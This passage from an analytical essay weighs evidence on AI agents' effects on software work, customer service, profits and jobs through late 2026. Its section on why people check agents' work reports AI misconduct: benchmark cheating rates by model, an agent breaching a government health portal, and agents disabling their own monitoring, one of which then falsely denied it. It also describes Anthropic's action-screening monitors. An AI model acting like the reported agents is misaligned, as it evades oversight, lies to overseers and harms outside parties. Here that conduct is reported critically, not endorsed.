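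Still, several estimates rose over the same few months. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a September document put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

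### Developers with and without AI

Outside the AI companies, the best evidence about software comes from experiments that randomize when people may use AI. METR ran one from February to June 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes its design. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools, mainly a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

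The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. They knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer would.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first one. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

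| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks AI probably did save time, and that the true saving is larger than the table suggests, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

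A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks a developer submits, and half the time on the ones held back. If the held-back tasks make up 30% of the developer's work, the overall saving is

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 18%

The trial would show 4%. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task took when they did something else while the agent worked. METR called the results an unreliable signal and is redesigning the experiment.

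Asking people is easier, but they tend to exaggerate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents may have been doing extra tasks that AI makes quick, such as making an unnecessary interactive chart.

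METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

The way people use coding agents helps explain why large amounts of code produce smaller gains. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically decided what to do and left Claude to decide how, so even an agent that writes code ten times faster would still need someone to decide what to build. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

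### Three customer service departments

Outside software, the best-known attempts to hand a whole function to AI are in customer service. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it said was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

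The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself faster. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. A month later it apologized and withdrew the cuts, saying it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant. The employees' union said calls had been increasing and the bank was offering overtime to cope.

Salesforce, an American software company, made a much larger change. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents to other companies, so it had a reason to advertise the result.

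Customer service chats are easy to count, but it is hard to judge how well they went. A chat that ends quickly counts as handled even if the customer gives up, and the company may not find out until the customer leaves. All three firms used systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so their difficulties are weak evidence of what agents can do now. They are more useful for deciding when to date a change. Someone who recorded Klarna's change in February 2024 would have had to revise the entry 15 months later, so a forecaster estimating d should wait until a new arrangement has lasted a year or so before counting it.

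### Adoption, profit and jobs

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Both shares include businesses that draft emails with a chatbot as well as businesses that run their accounts departments with agents.

Spending is a better measure of how deeply firms use AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that, outside coding, users on Claude's business plan spend an average of under $75 a month. In June, one attempt at one long OSWorld 2.0 task cost about $72 with Claude Opus 4.8. Prices have fallen since, but most of these users probably use Claude to answer questions and edit documents, and delegate few long jobs to it.

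In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This figure counts companies, not money, so it would stay flat even if the companies already benefiting had doubled their gains.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The firms expect to use more AI over the next three years in every application except text generation. The report also tracks 12 signs that AI might be transforming the US economy. As of May, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the strong signs is the growing share of income going to owners of capital, but that share was rising long before AI agents existed. Productivity growth showed no break from recent years.

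A modest effect on productivity would be hard to see anyway. Suppose the quarter of businesses that use AI produce a quarter of output, and AI cuts the time needed for a fifth of their work by 20%. Total output per hour would then rise by about

0.25 × 0.2 × 20% = 1%

That is a third of a percentage point a year over three years, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. If AI had doubled the productivity of those businesses, the statistics would show it.

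Employment data are more detailed. Stanford's researchers followed 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations, or about 12% over the whole period, and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, or about 7%. These young workers made up 7.4% of the sample, so they have little effect on the total.

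Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline. It is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, which is consistent with AI being a cause. But a Danish study found the same pattern by age and no link to whether employers encouraged AI use, and another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Yale's Budget Lab found no relationship between exposure to AI and total employment.

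The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a larger gap in November 2026. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, and they name AI only as a possible cause. The size of the gap depends on whether the old trend would have continued.

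In April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old and could complete only software tasks a few minutes long, so agents doing whole jobs can't have started the decline. Chatbots that made existing staff faster might have contributed, and so might employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

The number of layoffs that companies themselves blame on AI is smaller. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 in the first half of 2026 by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. This count leaves out layoffs where the company didn't give AI as the reason, and includes any where the company blamed AI because it sounded better than the real reason. The dashboard also leaves out new jobs that AI creates.

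Evidence from call centers, where the effect might be clearest, is mixed. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center jobs worldwide were 5.3% below their December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But in the Philippines, contact centers and other outsourced business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's figure in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Some employers may be moving work to cheaper countries as well as automating it.

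### Why people still check the work

A firm that wants to stop checking an agent needs to know how often the agent will fail and how often it will cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes 25 scenarios that measure cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end of the range, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

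Ordinary office work may give agents less incentive to cheat than these scenarios do. But if the same rates applied at a firm that processes 50 invoices a day, or 12,500 a year, the best agent would cheat on about 100 of them and the worst on about 7,850. An employee who inspected a random 5% of the best agent's work would find about five of the 100 cases, which is enough to discover the problem, but would miss the other 95.

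The choice of model therefore matters as much as the general state of the technology. Two firms that tried AI agents in 2026 could reach opposite conclusions about whether to trust them because they used different models.

OpenAI's incident reports describe what can go wrong outside a test. The company began publishing them regularly in September, starting with six. By mid-October there were 19, most about events in May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

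In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), ABC News reported two other cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that OpenAI uses to monitor them. One of the agents then falsely denied it. Nineteen reports don't establish how common such incidents are, because OpenAI's agents perform an enormous number of tasks. But an employer can't rely on a monitor that the agent can switch off, or on the agent's own account of what it did.

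Anthropic's use of agents shows what replacing human checks involves. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Software screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked at least 21,000 actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

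That arrangement lets a company delegate work to agents on a large scale, but it took one of the world's leading AI companies to build it. A three-person accounts department would have to buy something similar or keep reading the agent's work. Even at Anthropic, nobody knows how many harmful actions both systems missed.

### Telling three explanations apart

Little has visibly changed outside software, perhaps because agents aren't good enough yet, because firms are slow to use agents that are, or because the effects don't show up in the data. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things about the same firms.

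If agents aren't good enough, even a firm with every advantage should still need people. Anthropic is close to being such a firm, and in August people still led nearly three-quarters of its research and development. Managers' slowness to adopt agents doesn't easily explain that. It also doesn't explain why agents failed to meet an employee's standard on Epoch AI's own work in November, since Epoch wanted to know whether they could. So the agents themselves are still a large part of the problem in jobs that depend on judgment. Anthropic found one sign of improvement in such work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in an internal test of choosing the next step at difficult points in real research, Claude's score against the human researcher rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

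If firms are slow to adopt AI, the same tool should be common in one place and rare in another where the work is similar. In programming, Kwa reckons that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in the last quarter of 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code made about 4% of the contributions on GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored. That figure leaves out other companies' agents and code that people copied from a chatbot, but the difference is too large for ability alone to explain. University researchers show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

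The explanation that effects go unmeasured is the hardest to test, because it predicts a lack of evidence. But it also predicts that gains should appear in careful measurements inside firms before they appear in national statistics. METR's second trial is weak evidence for this, and its missing tasks show how a real gain can escape measurement. But in the first trial, developers reported a gain that didn't exist. A firm that believes its unmeasured benefits are large should therefore check them, for example by comparing the time from order to payment in two similar departments, only one of which uses agents. Even then, the department using agents could look worse in the first year of a redesign, because of the J-curve.

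These explanations apply to different dates in the forecast. So far, the delay d can be estimated only for software. If capable coding agents arrived around December 2025, the delay at Anthropic was close to zero, and many other firms still haven't finished the change after a year. That is compatible with the range of three to 21 months in the earlier example, though 21 months may be too short for the slowest firms.

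In most other office work, AI agents don't yet act as well as AI models reason. The best agent in July met a client's standard on about 16% of freelance projects, so a forecaster who expects agents to meet it on half of them between early 2027 and mid-2028 would have predicted flat profits and small effects on employment in 2026. Profit and employment figures therefore can't yet show whether the forecast is right. They would count against it if, two or three years after agents passed the halfway mark, firms that do that kind of work still employed the same people to do it in the same way.
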